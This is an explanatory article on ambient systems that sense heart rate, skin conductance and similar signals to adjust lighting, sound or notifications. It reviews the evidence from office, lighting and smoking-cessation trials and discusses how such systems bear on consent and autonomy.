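# Ambient systems that optimize people's physiological states, and the problem of consent

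## What are systems that tune a room to the body, and how do they work?

A physiological closed loop is a system that measures a signal from a person's body, infers the person's state, changes the surroundings to move that state toward a target, and then measures again. For example, a woman writing against a deadline might wear a wristband that records her pulse. Her heart speeds up and stays fast for several minutes, and the software classes this as stress. It fades her desk lamp from cold white to a warmer, dimmer light and replaces the music in her headphones with the sound of rain. Ten minutes later her pulse has slowed, and the software gradually restores the lamp's original light. She may well not have noticed the lamp change, though she probably noticed the rain.

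Researchers have built far more elaborate versions. *Mediated Atmospheres* (Zhao, Azaria and Paradiso, 2017) describes a windowless office of 4.2 by 2.8 metres, fitted with 20 ceiling lights, a wide projection screen at the front of the desk, speakers, headphones and body sensors. Its control software could fade between more than 30 scenes copied from real places, including beaches, libraries, train rides and a rollercoaster. On a smaller scale, *Calmables* (2026) pairs a heart-rate ring with an earpiece that warms the ear when the wearer's heart rate departs from its baseline.

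### The loop, step by step

These systems start with a sensor. A wristband, for example, typically shines light into the skin and records how much comes back, which rises and falls as blood pulses through. Wrist movements such as typing add noise, so software filters the signal, discards the stretches that make no sense, and reduces the rest to a number such as beats per minute.

Next comes the inference from that number to a state. The simplest kind is a threshold, and Fairclough (2008), in *Fundamentals of physiological computing*, a review that set out the design problems of the field, distinguishes two sorts. One compares the signal with a fixed level, such as a set percentage of the person's normal heart rate. The other looks for a change, such as a rise of 20% since the last reading. A system can also look at several signals together and return a label, for instance "negative emotion"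 when heart rate and skin conductance form a certain pattern. The arithmetic need not be complicated. In one study Fairclough's group estimated how hard a person was working mentally with a single line:

effort = x₁ × breathing rate − x₂ × blink rate + constant

x₁ and x₂ are weights, so someone who breathes faster and blinks less is scored as trying harder. Whenever the estimate passed a trigger value, the system adapted. Breathing and blinking are proxies for effort, which means designers measure them because they cannot measure effort directly.

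The software then compares its estimate with the target state, the condition it is set to bring about. Somebody has to choose this target, such as calm in the desk scene or alertness in the cab of a lorry. A system that keeps people near a target uses negative feedback, as a thermostat does. When the measured state drifts away, the response pushes it back. Positive feedback widens the gap instead. Fairclough thinks it could suit games and learning, where a system might aim for more engagement as the player becomes more absorbed. The system could perhaps alternate this with calmer spells of negative feedback so that strain does not build up.

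After the comparison, the system acts and then checks whether the action worked, which is what separates a loop from an alarm. Fairclough's 2015 paper, *A Closed-Loop Perspective on Human-Computer Symbiosis*, calls this second-order adaptation. If a program offers help to a frustrated user and the signs of frustration persist, it can try calming music, wait, and measure a third time.

Some of these actions are noticeable and some are not, and engineers have a reason to prefer the unnoticeable ones. Fairclough points out that when a help window pops up, people ask themselves whether they really are stuck, and if they aren't, they conclude that the system is wrong. People don't judge an adjustment this way if they never notice it, so a designer can use unnoticed adjustments often, and their effects on a person might add up. In 2008, Fairclough acknowledged that little was known about whether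 such adjustments work. Still, the incentive he described favors them, which matters for consent.

### The signals

Heart rate is the number of beats per minute, while heart-rate variability measures how much the gap between beats varies. For example, four successive gaps of 820, 860, 810 and 850 milliseconds average 835, which makes a heart rate of about 72. The changes from each gap to the next are 40, −50 and 40 milliseconds. A common measure of variability squares those changes, averages the squares and takes the square root, giving about 44 milliseconds. If every gap were 835 milliseconds, the heart rate would be the same but the variability would be zero. Variability tends to be higher at rest, when the nerve that slows the heart is most active, and lower under strain, so designers often treat it as a proxy for relaxation. Zhao and colleagues used it as their indicator of recovery from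 stress.

Skin conductance is how easily a tiny electric current passes across the skin, usually measured at the fingers, palm or wrist. Sweat glands there respond to the branch of the nervous system that readies the body for action, so conductance rises within seconds when a person is frightened, but also when they are amused. Pupils widen with mental effort and excitement, but also in dim light, which makes them harder to interpret in a system that works mainly by changing the lighting. Cameras can also track the eyelids, since long, slow blinks are a sign of sleepiness.

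These signals mostly reflect arousal, the degree of bodily and mental activation from sleepy to highly excited. *Affective User Interfaces*, a 2025 handbook chapter by Salah and El Ali, describes the most widely used map of feeling, which the psychologist James Russell proposed in 1980. The map has arousal on one axis and valence, meaning pleasure or displeasure, on the other. Delight and panic are far apart in valence but similar in arousal, and a pulse sensor on its own mainly measures arousal. Even the full map is coarse. Salah and El Ali note that "depressed" and "bored" land very close together in a set of words that people had rated on arousal, valence and a third dimension, dominance.

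### Schedules, rules and learning

Much so-called smart lighting has no feedback loop. A lamp that turns amber at nine every evening follows a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone is in the room. Other systems use preset rules that respond to the body, such as playing rain sounds when a person's estimated stress passes a set level. These rules don't adapt to how the person has responded to them.

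A learning system changes its behaviour according to what has worked for a particular person. In *Real-time Work Environment Optimization using Multimodal Media and Body Sensor Network*, Zhao, Seitinger and colleagues (2021) built both kinds of control into the Mediated Atmospheres office, and nine people tried them. In the Preset Mode, the office responded to the occupant's physiological state by rules the researchers had set in advance. In the Learning Mode, it learned from the occupant's responses and could optimize for focus, recovery from stress, or both. Controlling every lamp, speaker and image as a separate variable would have been impractical, so the team reduced the problem to a model of the occupant's state with only a few dimensions.

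The learning can be simple. In Fairclough's account, the system starts with a stock of possible responses and gives each one a value based on how well it has worked on this user. The higher the value, the more likely the system is to pick that response again. Early adjustments seem erratic because the system is trying out defaults. With repetition they fit the person better, but over the years the system has to keep revising its model as the person ages or gets tired of the rain. *Intelligent ambiance*, Azaria's 2016 MIT thesis, used a more formal version called reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and comes to favour those that earn higher scores. The rule that produces the scores is the reward function. Someone has to write that rule too, and in a room of this kind it will usually include a body signal.

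Before someone consents to sit in a room that follows preset rules, the designer can show them the rules. If the system learns instead, the designer can describe the reward, the signals and the possible actions, but nobody can say in advance which scene the system will choose on a given day.

### Showing people their signal, or acting for them

Biofeedback uses much of the same equipment, but it shows people their own signal so that they can act on it. *Why Meditation Wearables Fail* (2026) divides the operation of such devices into four stages: sensing, classification, feedback and learning. The user does the learning. For example, a headband plays a sound when the measured brain rhythm is off target, and over many sessions the wearer discovers what brings it back. The device cannot relax the wearer itself, whereas the lamp and the rain in the desk scene act on the woman directly and complete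 the feedback loop whether or not she pays attention.

Products do not always fit this distinction. *Calmables* has the word "biofeedback" in its full title, but while its earpiece has a manual mode, in automatic mode it warms the ear without waiting for a request. *EarStreAM* (2026) falls in between. Its earpiece detects stress from heart rate and heart-rate variability, then starts a guided meditation that a language model writes for the wearer and adapts as the readings change. The system chooses the moment and the words, but the wearer still has to meditate. Such cases can usefully be judged by how much the effect depends on the person's awareness. Fairclough makes the related point that unnoticed adjustments give people no cue from which to learn to manage their own state.

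### Where the idea comes from

The closed loop came out of aviation research concerned with attention rather than comfort. In *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995) wanted to know how much of a flight deck designers could automate before the human operator stopped paying attention. They recorded the brain's electrical rhythms and used them to switch a set of tasks between manual and automatic. In this "biocybernetic loop", the task returned to manual control when the operator's engagement fell, so the operator had to take part again.

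They chose a signal by running several candidate formulas for engagement under negative feedback and then under positive feedback. Only a formula that tracks engagement should keep the loop steady under negative feedback and make it unstable under positive feedback. The formula that showed this contrast best divided the power of the fast beta rhythm, which goes with alertness, by the combined power of the slower alpha and theta rhythms. Freeman (1995), in a report to NASA, tested similar indices on people doing a tracking task that switched between manual and automatic in the same way.

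The MIT Media Lab introduced the idea of rooms that respond to emotion. In *Affective Computing*, a 1995 technical report that preceded her 1997 book of the same name, Picard defined the new field as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". She imagined "alive rooms" that sense how people feel and adjust the light, sound and temperature to match a mood or help create one. In her example, the host of a party asks the computer for a peaceful ambience, so a person makes the request, but the guests have no say in it. Picard also argued that computers that infer people's emotions should, for symmetry, show people what they have inferred. She drew on videophone experiments at Bell Labs, where she and her colleagues had found that they wanted to see the picture of themselves that the other side was getting.

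A third strand concerned attention. In *The Coming Age of Calm Technology*, Weiser and Brown (1996) of Xerox PARC expected computers to spread into walls, chairs and light switches. They argued that such machines would be bearable only if they stayed mostly at the periphery of attention, as the hum of an engine does for a driver. They also held that the individual, not the environment, must be in charge of moving things from the periphery to the centre and back. Later work on ambient systems kept the machines in the background but did not always keep this condition. A driver can attend to the engine as soon as it sounds odd, but no one can do the same with a lamp that changes too slowly to notice.

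By 2008 Fairclough had drawn the brain signals, the emotions and the unobtrusive interface together under the name physiological computing.

### Whose target

Explaining what is troubling about these systems requires three terms. Autonomy is a person's capacity and standing to govern their own life by reasons they accept. Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives voluntarily, understanding what it covers and free to withdraw it. The affective computing group at the MIT Media Lab applies this standard to its own experiments, including those meant to evoke emotions. Measured wellbeing is the score that a system derives from body signals and treats as how well a person is doing, though it can rise without the person feeling any better.

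People routinely change their own state with coffee, exercise and music, so for Fairclough the issue is "who retains control over the process". Coffee drinkers choose how much to drink and when. A loop takes over part of that choice by design, because it could not respond to a state people have not noticed if it needed their approval first. Fairclough accepts that users have to cede a degree of control to what he calls a "machine with an agenda".

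The same equipment can serve the user's goals or someone else's. The woman at the desk might have set the target herself, because she sleeps badly after tense days, or her employer might have set it to keep her alert until six o'clock. The wristband, the filter and the lamp would be identical in both cases, and she might not be able to tell who had chosen the target. Fairclough's own example is a loop that raises a company's productivity, which could "enfranchise the board of directors whilst enslaving their employees". That is strong language, and the two interests will often coincide, since most people would like to concentrate better at work, but they conflict when someone is tired and ought to go home. MIT Media Lab's *Mediated Atmosphere* project page relies on the shared interest, presenting worker satisfaction as the key to retention and productivity. The project's industry partners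 are Philips, Bose and the furniture maker Steelcase.

In *Reflective Computing*, Akhtar (2026) examined 134 interactive systems from thirty years of research and found that the system, rather than the user, sets the pace in 51 of them. Fifty-six of the papers do not discuss the inner states that their systems collect. Akhtar picked the systems as notable examples, so the counts describe influential designs rather than the whole field, and many of the systems have nothing to do with rooms.

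Fairclough's first safeguard is that users must be able to disable the adaptation at any time, and his second is that they can remove individual responses from the system's list. Both assume that users know the system is running. The woman at the desk could switch off the rain, but she couldn't choose to stop the lamp from adapting until she learned that it was part of the system.

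## Do lighting, sound and notifications tuned to the body do what they promise?

Judging by small trials, they do to some extent. Researchers have shown that light, sound and images can change how restful a room seems, and can shift the heart measures that designers use as proxies for stress. There is much less evidence that systems that read the body work better than simpler ones. For the woman at the desk, the simplest alternative is a lamp with a dial, which wouldn't reduce her privacy and would leave her in control. None of the office studies below compared a sensing room with one that people adjusted by hand.

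### The MIT office

Zhao and colleagues began by testing their scenes without any feedback loop. In the 2017 study of the Mediated Atmospheres office, 29 students and office workers each spent about an hour alone in the room and went through five scenes in random order. One was an autumn forest with a stream, under dim, warm light. Another was a university library under bright white light. There were also three kites against a blue sky, with the sound of waves, and a walk through the crowds of Shibuya in Tokyo. The fifth was the plain office with a blank screen. In each scene people did a reading exercise from a graduate admissions test, took a break, and then rated the scene from −2 to 2 for concentrated work and for recovery from mental effort. These were the average ratings:

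| Scene | Focus | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Forest | 1.07 | 1.21 |
| Library | 0.76 | −0.06 |
| Plain office | 0.64 | −0.44 |
| Kites | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| City | −1.00 | 0.53 |

The forest, the kites and the city all did better than the plain office for recovery, by more than chance would readily explain. None did so for focus, and the city was worse for focus than everything else. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a plain office already suits concentration. They also tested attention with the Necker cube, a wire-frame drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. People who can direct their attention well can hold one orientation for longer. Participants did no better on this test in the scenes they had rated good for focus than in the others. They did do better in the library than in the city scene, set in Shibuya, but that difference is unsurprising.

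The heart data are more encouraging, though the effect is small. The team used each person's own ratings to sort their scenes into restorative and non-restorative ones, then compared heart-rate variability between the two groups. Measured in standard deviations from the person's own average, variability averaged 0.08 in the restorative scenes and −0.14 in the others, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The paper describes this as 1.5 times higher, but a ratio is meaningless on a scale that crosses zero. People's variability was above their personal average 47% of the time in restorative scenes and 39% of the time in the others.

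Even this modest result has two weaknesses. People rated each scene at the end of the session, so someone who had relaxed for an unrelated reason might have credited the scene. The researchers also chose heart-rate variability, head position and neutral facial expression from a larger set of signals because these were the most salient in a preliminary analysis. Choosing measures this way makes chance findings more likely.

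The study does establish fairly well that people differ. The city scene restored some participants and had the opposite effect on others. That is the best argument for a room that learns, since no single scene would suit everyone. Azaria's learning agent for the same office aimed at heart-rate recovery while giving some weight to what occupants preferred or requested, but *Intelligent ambiance* evaluated it in simulations based on real occupants' data.

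Nine people, some of them experts on the built environment, then tried the full loop in the 2021 study. *Smart office uses biosensors and machine learning to optimize individual work environments* (Zhao, 2018) reports 33 scenes, which the software arranged by dimensions that included focus and restoration. Users could ask for more of either, and the software used each person's sensor readings to place the scenes along these dimensions.

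In the Learning Mode, Zhao and colleagues found that participants spent more time focused when the system optimized for both focus and recovery than when it optimized for focus alone. Participants also spent twice as long in a state of high recovery when the system optimized for recovery rather than focus. Both modes scored above 82 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, on which the average product scores about 68.

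If the result about focus holds, a system that pursues only focus produces less of it than one that also lets people rest. A plausible mechanism is that directed attention tires, and a few minutes by a projected stream may restore it. An employer who targeted focus alone would then be defeating the purpose, quite apart from the effect on staff.

Nine people is a very small sample for this claim. A study that compares nine people with themselves has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about as large as its standard deviation across people. With 29 people, the average difference can be about half that size. Studies this small miss most real effects and tend to exaggerate the ones they find.

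The comparisons were also easy ones. Doubling recovery time relative to a system with a different goal shows that the software can steer people toward its target, but not that they recovered more than they would have in a plain office or with a scene they had picked themselves. The system computed its focus indicator from signals such as heart-rate variability and facial expression, so "time focused" probably means time when that indicator was high. In the 2017 study, the scenes that people rated good for focus went with lowered heads and neutral faces, so someone staring blankly at the desk might be measured as focused.

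### Light that follows the pulse

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *DeLight*, used room lighting as biofeedback. Twelve university researchers did timed arithmetic problems in three five-minute rounds. One round had no feedback. In another, the light shifted towards orange as the person's heart rate rose and its variability fell, and in the remaining one it shifted towards blue.

Heart rate rose 9.1% above its resting level without feedback, but only 2.6% with either colour of light. Heart rate variability fell 9.8% without feedback and 8.4% with blue light, but rose 1.8% with orange. Heart readings were therefore best with the orange light, but people reported feeling most stressed with it. Their average stress rating on a nine-point scale was 6.33 with orange, 5.5 with blue and 4.17 without feedback.

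The instructions probably explain much of this. Before the feedback rounds, the researchers told participants that the light might turn orange or blue when their stress was high, and that they should try to relax to bring the original colour back. Breathing deeply is one way to relax, and it quickly raises heart-rate variability whether or not the person feels any better. This comes close to proxy gaming, which means raising a proxy without improving what it stands for, except that here people did it themselves at the researchers' request. They had no such instruction in the round without feedback, so the gap in heart rate might come from being told to relax rather than from the lamps. A fourth round with the instruction but ordinary light would have separated the two. The outcomes also don't include how many problems people solved, so participants may have slowed their pulse by doing less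 arithmetic.

The study also makes it harder to call any one colour calming. Participants associated the orange light with their stress more strongly than the blue light, and they found the blue more relaxing. Yet the forest scene got the highest recovery rating at MIT with the warmest and dimmest light of the five scenes, and the lamp in the desk scene turns warm to soothe. Yu and colleagues had told participants that orange meant stress. A colour's effect may depend partly on what people take it to mean, in which case designers can't rely on a fixed list of calming colours.

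Their second study covered only relaxation, and its result is stronger. Twenty students did a stressful colour-word test, then spent five minutes slowing their breathing using either the lamps or a graph on a tablet. They repeated the test before trying the other display. With the lamps, a handheld one brightened as they breathed in, the lights around them brightened as they breathed out, and all the lights turned from white to blue as their variability improved. Breathing slowed from about 16 breaths a minute at rest to 7.8 with the graph and 6.8 with the lamps, but the difference between the two displays was not significant.

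The ratings of relaxation did differ. They averaged 3.9 after the stressful test, 5.16 after the graph and 7.53 after the lamps, compared with 6.85 after people had rested quietly at the start. Nine of the twenty felt no more relaxed after the graph than after the test. Both displays carried information about the same heartbeat, so this is a fair comparison between a screen and a room, and people found the room clearly more relaxing. It is still unclear whether the feedback mattered, because Yu and colleagues did not include a session of slow breathing under blue light that didn't respond to the pulse. That might have felt just as good.

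### Light that follows the clock

Zhang, Campanella and colleagues (2020), in *Impacts of Dynamic LED Lighting on the Well-Being and Experience*, studied lights that followed a fixed schedule and did not respond to the body. The study therefore does not directly test physiological closed loops, but it does test one component, dynamic lighting. Fifteen employees of a large medical institution in the American Midwest worked in a laboratory office for about four months, with four weeks under each of four lighting conditions.

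Two conditions kept the light constant, at levels typical of Japanese and of American offices. The other two started the day brighter and bluer, then grew dimmer and warmer during the afternoon. Participants wore wristbands that recorded skin conductance, slept on mattresses with sensors underneath, and rated their stress, mood and alertness five times a day.

The researchers expected the changing light to reduce stress while maintaining productivity. It made no significant difference to either, and the skin conductance measurements were consistent with the survey results. People felt more alert at 1 p.m. under the Japanese version of the lighting (p = 0.015), but this was one of ten comparisons, across five times of day and two versions. If the ten were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about one time in seven.

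The effects at night were worse. Under the American version, people slept about 32 minutes less and fell asleep about 20 minutes later than under constant light. Under the Japanese version, they slept as long as before but rated their sleep as poorer. The 32-minute loss is harder to attribute to chance (p < 0.001), but everyone shared one office and went through each condition in the same weeks, so anything else that changed over those months may have contributed. For example, participants rated the background noise as better under the changing Japanese light, perhaps because construction work nearby had just ended.

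A closed-loop system that reads a wristband only from nine to five would have no record of this loss of sleep, so it could keep choosing lighting that helps the wearer in the afternoon but disrupts their sleep that night. Its designers would have to look for such harms outside the hours and the room in which the system operates.

### Why a pulse that falls proves little

*EarStreAM* describes a fully closed-loop system, but it is a demonstration for conference visitors, and no outcome trial has measured its effect. The system's baseline combines population norms for the wearer's age, gender and fitness with five minutes of the wearer's own readings, which carry 70% of the weight. By default, it infers stress when heart rate is more than 10% above baseline (above 77 beats per minute for someone with a baseline of 70) and heart rate variability is more than 10% below. To avoid mistaking physical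 activity for stress, it also checks motion sensors and holds back after sustained movement. A trial would also have to rule out movement as the cause of the readings.

If the stress lasts, a synthetic voice reads the meditation in segments of about 280 words. After each segment, the software checks heart rate again and ends the session if it is at or below the baseline. The software also uses heart-rate variability to decide when to start the meditation, but not when to end it, because variability responds more slowly. At the conference, the developers lowered the threshold to 3% and could use cold water and mental arithmetic to stress willing visitors.

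The stopping rule guarantees that heart rate will have returned to baseline by the end of every completed meditation, so finding this in a month's log would not show that the meditations work. A looser measure, such as heart rate ten minutes after the start, could also mislead. Heart rate goes up and down all day, and the system acts only when it is unusually high, so the next readings will tend to be lower even if the earpiece plays nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It could also explain why the pulse of the woman at the desk had slowed ten minutes after the lamp changed.

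The remedy is to randomly withhold the meditation on some of the occasions that call for it and compare the results. Mobile health researchers have developed a type of trial that does this.

### Randomizing each prompt

A just-in-time adaptive intervention is a program that decides during the day whether to offer support, and what kind, based on how the person is doing at that moment. It might send a breathing exercise when stress is high and leave the person alone when they are driving. An ordinary randomized trial could show whether people do better with such a program than without it, but not whether the prompts themselves helped or came at the right moments.

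In a micro-randomized trial, software in effect flips a coin at every point where it could send a prompt, so each participant is randomized again and again. Researchers then look at what happens shortly afterwards. Because some prompts go unsent at moments that qualified for one, natural recovery affects both sides of the comparison equally. *The stratified micro-randomized trial design* (2017) extends the method to states that come and go, such as stress. The quantity of interest, in simplified form, is

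β(t; x) = average outcome after a prompt − average outcome after no prompt

where t is the time and x is the person's state at that time, with 1 for stressed and 0 for not stressed. Averaging over the whole study gives one effect for stressed moments and another for unstressed ones. If prompts help just as much when people are calm, there is little reason to make them wear a stress sensor.

If someone is stressed for one hour of a ten-hour day and the coin has the same odds throughout, nine prompts out of ten will arrive when the person is calm. The stratified design therefore uses different odds in the two states so that both effects can be estimated. It also allows the effect to change over time. In its worked example of mindfulness reminders, the effect starts at zero, grows as people practise the exercises, peaks on day five, and then declines as they get used to the reminders.

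*Sense2Stop* (Battalio, Conroy and colleagues, 2021) is the trial that applied this most directly to stress sensing. The paper sets out a plan for smokers who are trying to quit and whose relapses are often triggered by stress. Wearable sensors classify participants' minutes as stressed or unstressed. The system then randomly sends or withholds a prompt to do a stress-management exercise on the phone, averaging 2.5 to 3 prompts a day. According to the registry copy at MedPath, the phone vibrates and the relaxation app opens by itself. The primary outcome is the probability of being stressed in the two hours after a prompt, compared with two hours after no prompt, during the first ten days without cigarettes.

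ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists the *Sense2Stop* trial as completed, but Battalio and colleagues' paper is a protocol and reports no effect size. Because the trial can prompt people in both stressed and unstressed minutes, it can test whether the timing matters, which none of the office studies could. Its weak point may be the primary outcome. If the same sensors are used to time the prompt and to measure stress afterwards, slow breathing during the exercise could register as success even if the person feels no different. The secondary outcomes, smoking lapses and episodes of overeating, don't have this problem.

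*Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation* (Vinci, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reports a micro-randomized trial of mindfulness prompts for smokers who wore sensors. The group's earlier protocol, *Smoking Cessation Using Wearable Sensors* (Hernandez, Wetter and colleagues, 2021), presents mindfulness as a way to deal with discomfort, including withdrawal and craving. A slower pulse would therefore be the wrong test, because a prompt could succeed even if the smoker stayed tense, as long as they noticed the craving and let it pass.

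*Improving Engagement and Efficacy of mHealth Micro-Interventions for Stress Coping* (2024) is a field study of short exercises on the phone. Participants rated their stress on a seven-point scale before and after. In an early phase without the exercises, one group's stress rose by an average of 0.14 points between the two ratings. In a later phase, it fell by 0.39 points with randomly chosen exercises and by 0.64 with exercises that software had matched to the person and the context. The difference between no exercise and a random one was therefore 0.53 points, and personalization added another 0.25. Having an exercise to do seems to matter about twice as much as having software choose it, although the phases came one after the other, so the 0.53 points could include changes that would have happened anyway.

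The outcome least tied to a system's own sensors comes from a trial of Quit Sense, a smartphone app that helps smokers learn which situations make them want to smoke and supports them in those situations. *An Automated, Online Feasibility Randomized Controlled Trial of a Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention* assigned 209 people to usual care, with or without the app. Six months later, 12 of the 104 people in the app group (11.5%) had stayed off cigarettes, against 2.9% of the others. The researchers checked this with saliva samples, whose results, unlike heart rate, aren't affected by slow breathing. The numbers are small, and only 39% of participants who should have posted back a usable sample did so. Three quarters of the app group installed the app and set a quit date, and about half of those used it for more than a week. The trial also tested the app as a whole, so it doesn't show how much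 of the benefit came from good timing.

### When to interrupt

Notifications can also be held back until a person can deal with them. This requires an estimate of interruptibility, or how well someone could cope with an interruption right now, and body signals are only one possible source for it. *Sensing Interruptibility in the Office* (Züger, Müller and colleagues, 2018) compared body signals with computer activity, using two weeks of data from 13 professional software developers. Computer activity predicted interruptibility correctly 74.8% of the time, and biometric data (heart, sleep and physical activity) 68.3%. Combining the two gave 75.7%.

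The body sensors therefore added less than one percentage point to what the keyboard and mouse already revealed. A study of thirteen developers cannot establish whether the same is true for nurses or lorry drivers, who spend less of the day typing. For office work at a computer, though, the finding suggests that anyone who wants to add a pulse sensor should have to show that it helps. Computer monitoring is intrusive too, but an office that already uses it would gain very little here by also collecting heartbeats.

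A related system used no body signals and had by far the largest trial in this area. FlowLight is a small desk lamp that works like a traffic light, showing colleagues whether someone is available or busy, based on that person's computer activity. Züger, Corley and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Interruptions at Work*, gave it to 449 people in 12 countries and reported 46% fewer interruptions. The lamp gives colleagues information and leaves them to decide whether to walk over, rather than trying to alter anyone's bodily state. It may also work partly by reminding people that interruptions are disruptive, which participants said they had become more aware of.

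### Novelty, placebo and the missing dial

The office studies that did use body signals were mostly too short to show what living with such a system would be like. At MIT each scene lasted around ten minutes, and the DeLight sessions lasted five. A scene of a stream in a windowless room is pleasant at first but might become irritating by the third week. Zhao warns that the same technology can produce an "irritating, elevator-music type of experience". The usability scores from 2021 have the same limitation, since people tend to rate an impressive prototype generously.

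Expectation is a harder problem, because people in a room full of sensors and waterfalls know that somebody hopes they will relax, and knowing this can itself relax them. Devices that play people a false, slow heartbeat can calm them too. Researchers can hide whether a forest scene is responding to the person sitting in it, even though they can't hide the scene itself. The software could drive the scenes from a recording of somebody else's pulse while keeping the lamps, music and number of changes the same. If people did equally well, the benefit would come from the scenes or the expectation rather than the feedback loop. Zhao and colleagues cite a relaxation game that Chittaro and Sioni (2014) compared with an "affective placebo", so the idea was available to designers of responsive rooms.

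In the 2017 study, people's hearts responded best to the scenes they said were restorative. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a system could start from users' ratings and refine them with sensors in the background. The finding also suggests that if people can tell which scenes help them, letting them choose from a menu might achieve most of the benefit without sensors. Having the choice may be part of the benefit. The same paper cites survey evidence that employees who are free to choose where they work are more satisfied, engaged and productive.

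Supporters of the loop reasonably reply that people absorbed in a deadline often don't notice they need a break, so they won't open the menu. On this view, the sensor is useful for picking the moment, while the person can pick the scene. This claim is narrower than the case for a room that manages everything, and a micro-randomized trial could test it by having the office offer breaks at stressed and unstressed moments and letting occupants choose the scene.

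## What can a body signal say about focus or stress?

A room can offer a break at the right moment only if its sensors can detect that moment. A wristband can measure fairly well how activated someone's body is. It is much worse at showing whether the person feels stressed, and there is even less evidence that it can show whether they are concentrating.

A fast pulse has many possible causes, so a designer who treats it as a sign of stress may be wrong. Fear, joy and exercise all raise the heart rate, and coffee can too in some people. If the woman at the desk has just run up the stairs, or has finally thought of her closing sentence, her pulse may look much as it does when she panics about the deadline. In Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?*, the psychologist Eiko Fried adds sexual arousal to the list. Denise van der Mee, who studies smartwatches, told VU Amsterdam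 that her husband's heart speeds up with excitement when he plays a video game, and that a watch can't distinguish this from stress.

The reverse inference is also unreliable, because stress does not always produce the same signs. *Ten questions concerning the impact of environmental stress on office workers* (Awada, Becerik-Gerber and colleagues, 2023) reviews the signs of stress that researchers have used in offices. Skin temperature rose under stress in some studies and fell in others, and the findings on typing and mouse movements were also contradictory. This may be partly because people respond to how they judge a demand, which they treat as a challenge if they expect to cope and as a threat if they don't. The review *Mental Stress Detection Using Physiological Sensors and Artificial Intelligence* reports that age, sex, body mass and fitness also change how strongly a person's body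 reacts to the same stressor.

Blinking can be hard to interpret. Awada and colleagues list more frequent blinking as a sign of stress, but in Fairclough's formula for mental effort, less frequent blinking counts as a sign of effort. Someone who is both stressed and working hard might blink at her usual rate.

### Three months of watches and questions

*Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data in a Large Student Sample* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) compared data from a consumer watch with self-reports from nearly 800 students in the Netherlands. The students wore a Garmin Vivosmart 4 for 85 days. Four times a day, their phones prompted them to rate "I feel stressed right now" and "I feel tired right now" from 1 to 7. Each morning they also rated how well they had slept.

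Every three minutes the watch produces a stress score from 0 to 100, using heart rate, heart-rate variability and movement. The formula belongs to the company Firstbeat, which has not published enough detail for others to reproduce it. The watch also estimates how long the wearer slept and gives a "body battery" score that is supposed to show how much energy they have left. Siepe and colleagues averaged the stress and battery scores over the half hour around each question. They checked whether a student who felt more stressed than usual also had a higher score than usual.

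| | Students | Change in the watch's measure per extra point on the student's rating | Standardized association | Students whose link runs the opposite way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 730 | Stress score 0.49 points higher | 0.026 | about 35% |
| Tiredness | 781 | Body battery 1.55 points lower | −0.082 | about 17% |
| Sleep quality | 709 | About 20 minutes more sleep | 0.26 | about 6% |

A standardized association of 0 means no link, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The last column is calculated from the spread between individuals that Siepe and colleagues report, assuming, as their model does, that the students' associations form a bell curve.

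For stress, the watch's scores had almost no overlap with students' own ratings. If a student's rating went from the lowest to the highest, the watch's score would rise by only three points out of 100 on average. The time of day mattered far more, with scores about 19 points higher at midday than in the morning. For roughly a third of students, a higher stress score went with feeling slightly less stressed. Siepe and colleagues also averaged the readings over periods from 15 minutes to four hours, before, around and after each question, but the link never exceeded 0.67 points.

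The body battery did a little better, although the model's predictions of it were typically off by about 20 points. The sleep result is much stronger. It is also stronger than it looks, because the students rated the quality of their sleep while the watch estimated its length, so even a perfect watch would not have matched their answers exactly.

The study has some weaknesses. The researchers did not preregister the analysis, and about a third of the answers and around 40% of the watch readings were missing. The students were also not very stressed, with an average rating of 2.43, and the project had excluded people with moderate or severe depression. A link is harder to find when most ratings are low.

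The fault may also lie partly in Garmin's score rather than in the pulse. About 57% of all stress scores were between 0 and 25, with suspiciously many at exactly 25, the highest value that the watch labels as rest. Siepe and colleagues speculate that the formula limits how often people are told they are stressed.

*Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues, 2025) found some support for this in the laboratory. Sixty people rested and did stressful mental tasks while wearing the same model of watch and a chest strap that recorded the heart's electrical activity. The Garmin score differed between rest and stress, but heart rate had the strongest association with how stressed people said they felt, and the Garmin score added very little. Turning the pulse into a stress score seems to have lost some information a designer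 would want. Siepe and colleagues' result therefore counts against this score, but it doesn't set a limit on what heart rate can show.

In *Are you stressed or just excited?*, van der Mee and colleagues compared the Stress Score with the moods that 95 students reported five times a day for 28 days. The score was lower when the students felt calm or relaxed. It was associated with positive moods of high and moderate intensity but not with negative moods, so it is something like a measure of not being relaxed. The researchers call the name "Stress Score" incorrect and misleading. A room that used the score as a trigger might dim the lights for someone who was enjoying her work.

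### Why laboratory results look better

Detectors often do very well in laboratories, and the Garmin comparison suggests this is partly because most laboratory studies only test whether they can tell a stressful task from rest. That is easier than telling how stressed somebody feels.

Kwon, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *When Wellness Stress Detection Enters Healthcare Workflows*, tested stress detectors on three sets of recordings from the same kind of wristband. In the first, people gave a speech and did mental arithmetic in front of others, a standard way to induce stress. The second used a colour-word test and a milder interview. The third came from 15 nurses working hospital shifts. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a randomly chosen stressed period above an unstressed one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. A simple count of rises in skin conductance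 scored 0.90 on the first set, 0.56 on the second and 0.55 on the nurses. More complex models did no better overall.

The high score partly reflects a real bodily response. Kwon and colleagues compared only periods with similar heart rates and found that skin conductance and temperature still separated stress from rest in the first set, with a score of 0.94. However, the stressful task also made people stand up and talk, and wrist movement alone separated the two conditions with a score of 0.83. In the second set, where people mostly sat, movement didn't help separate them. Even in the first set, the detector's performance fell almost to chance during the periods with the most movement.

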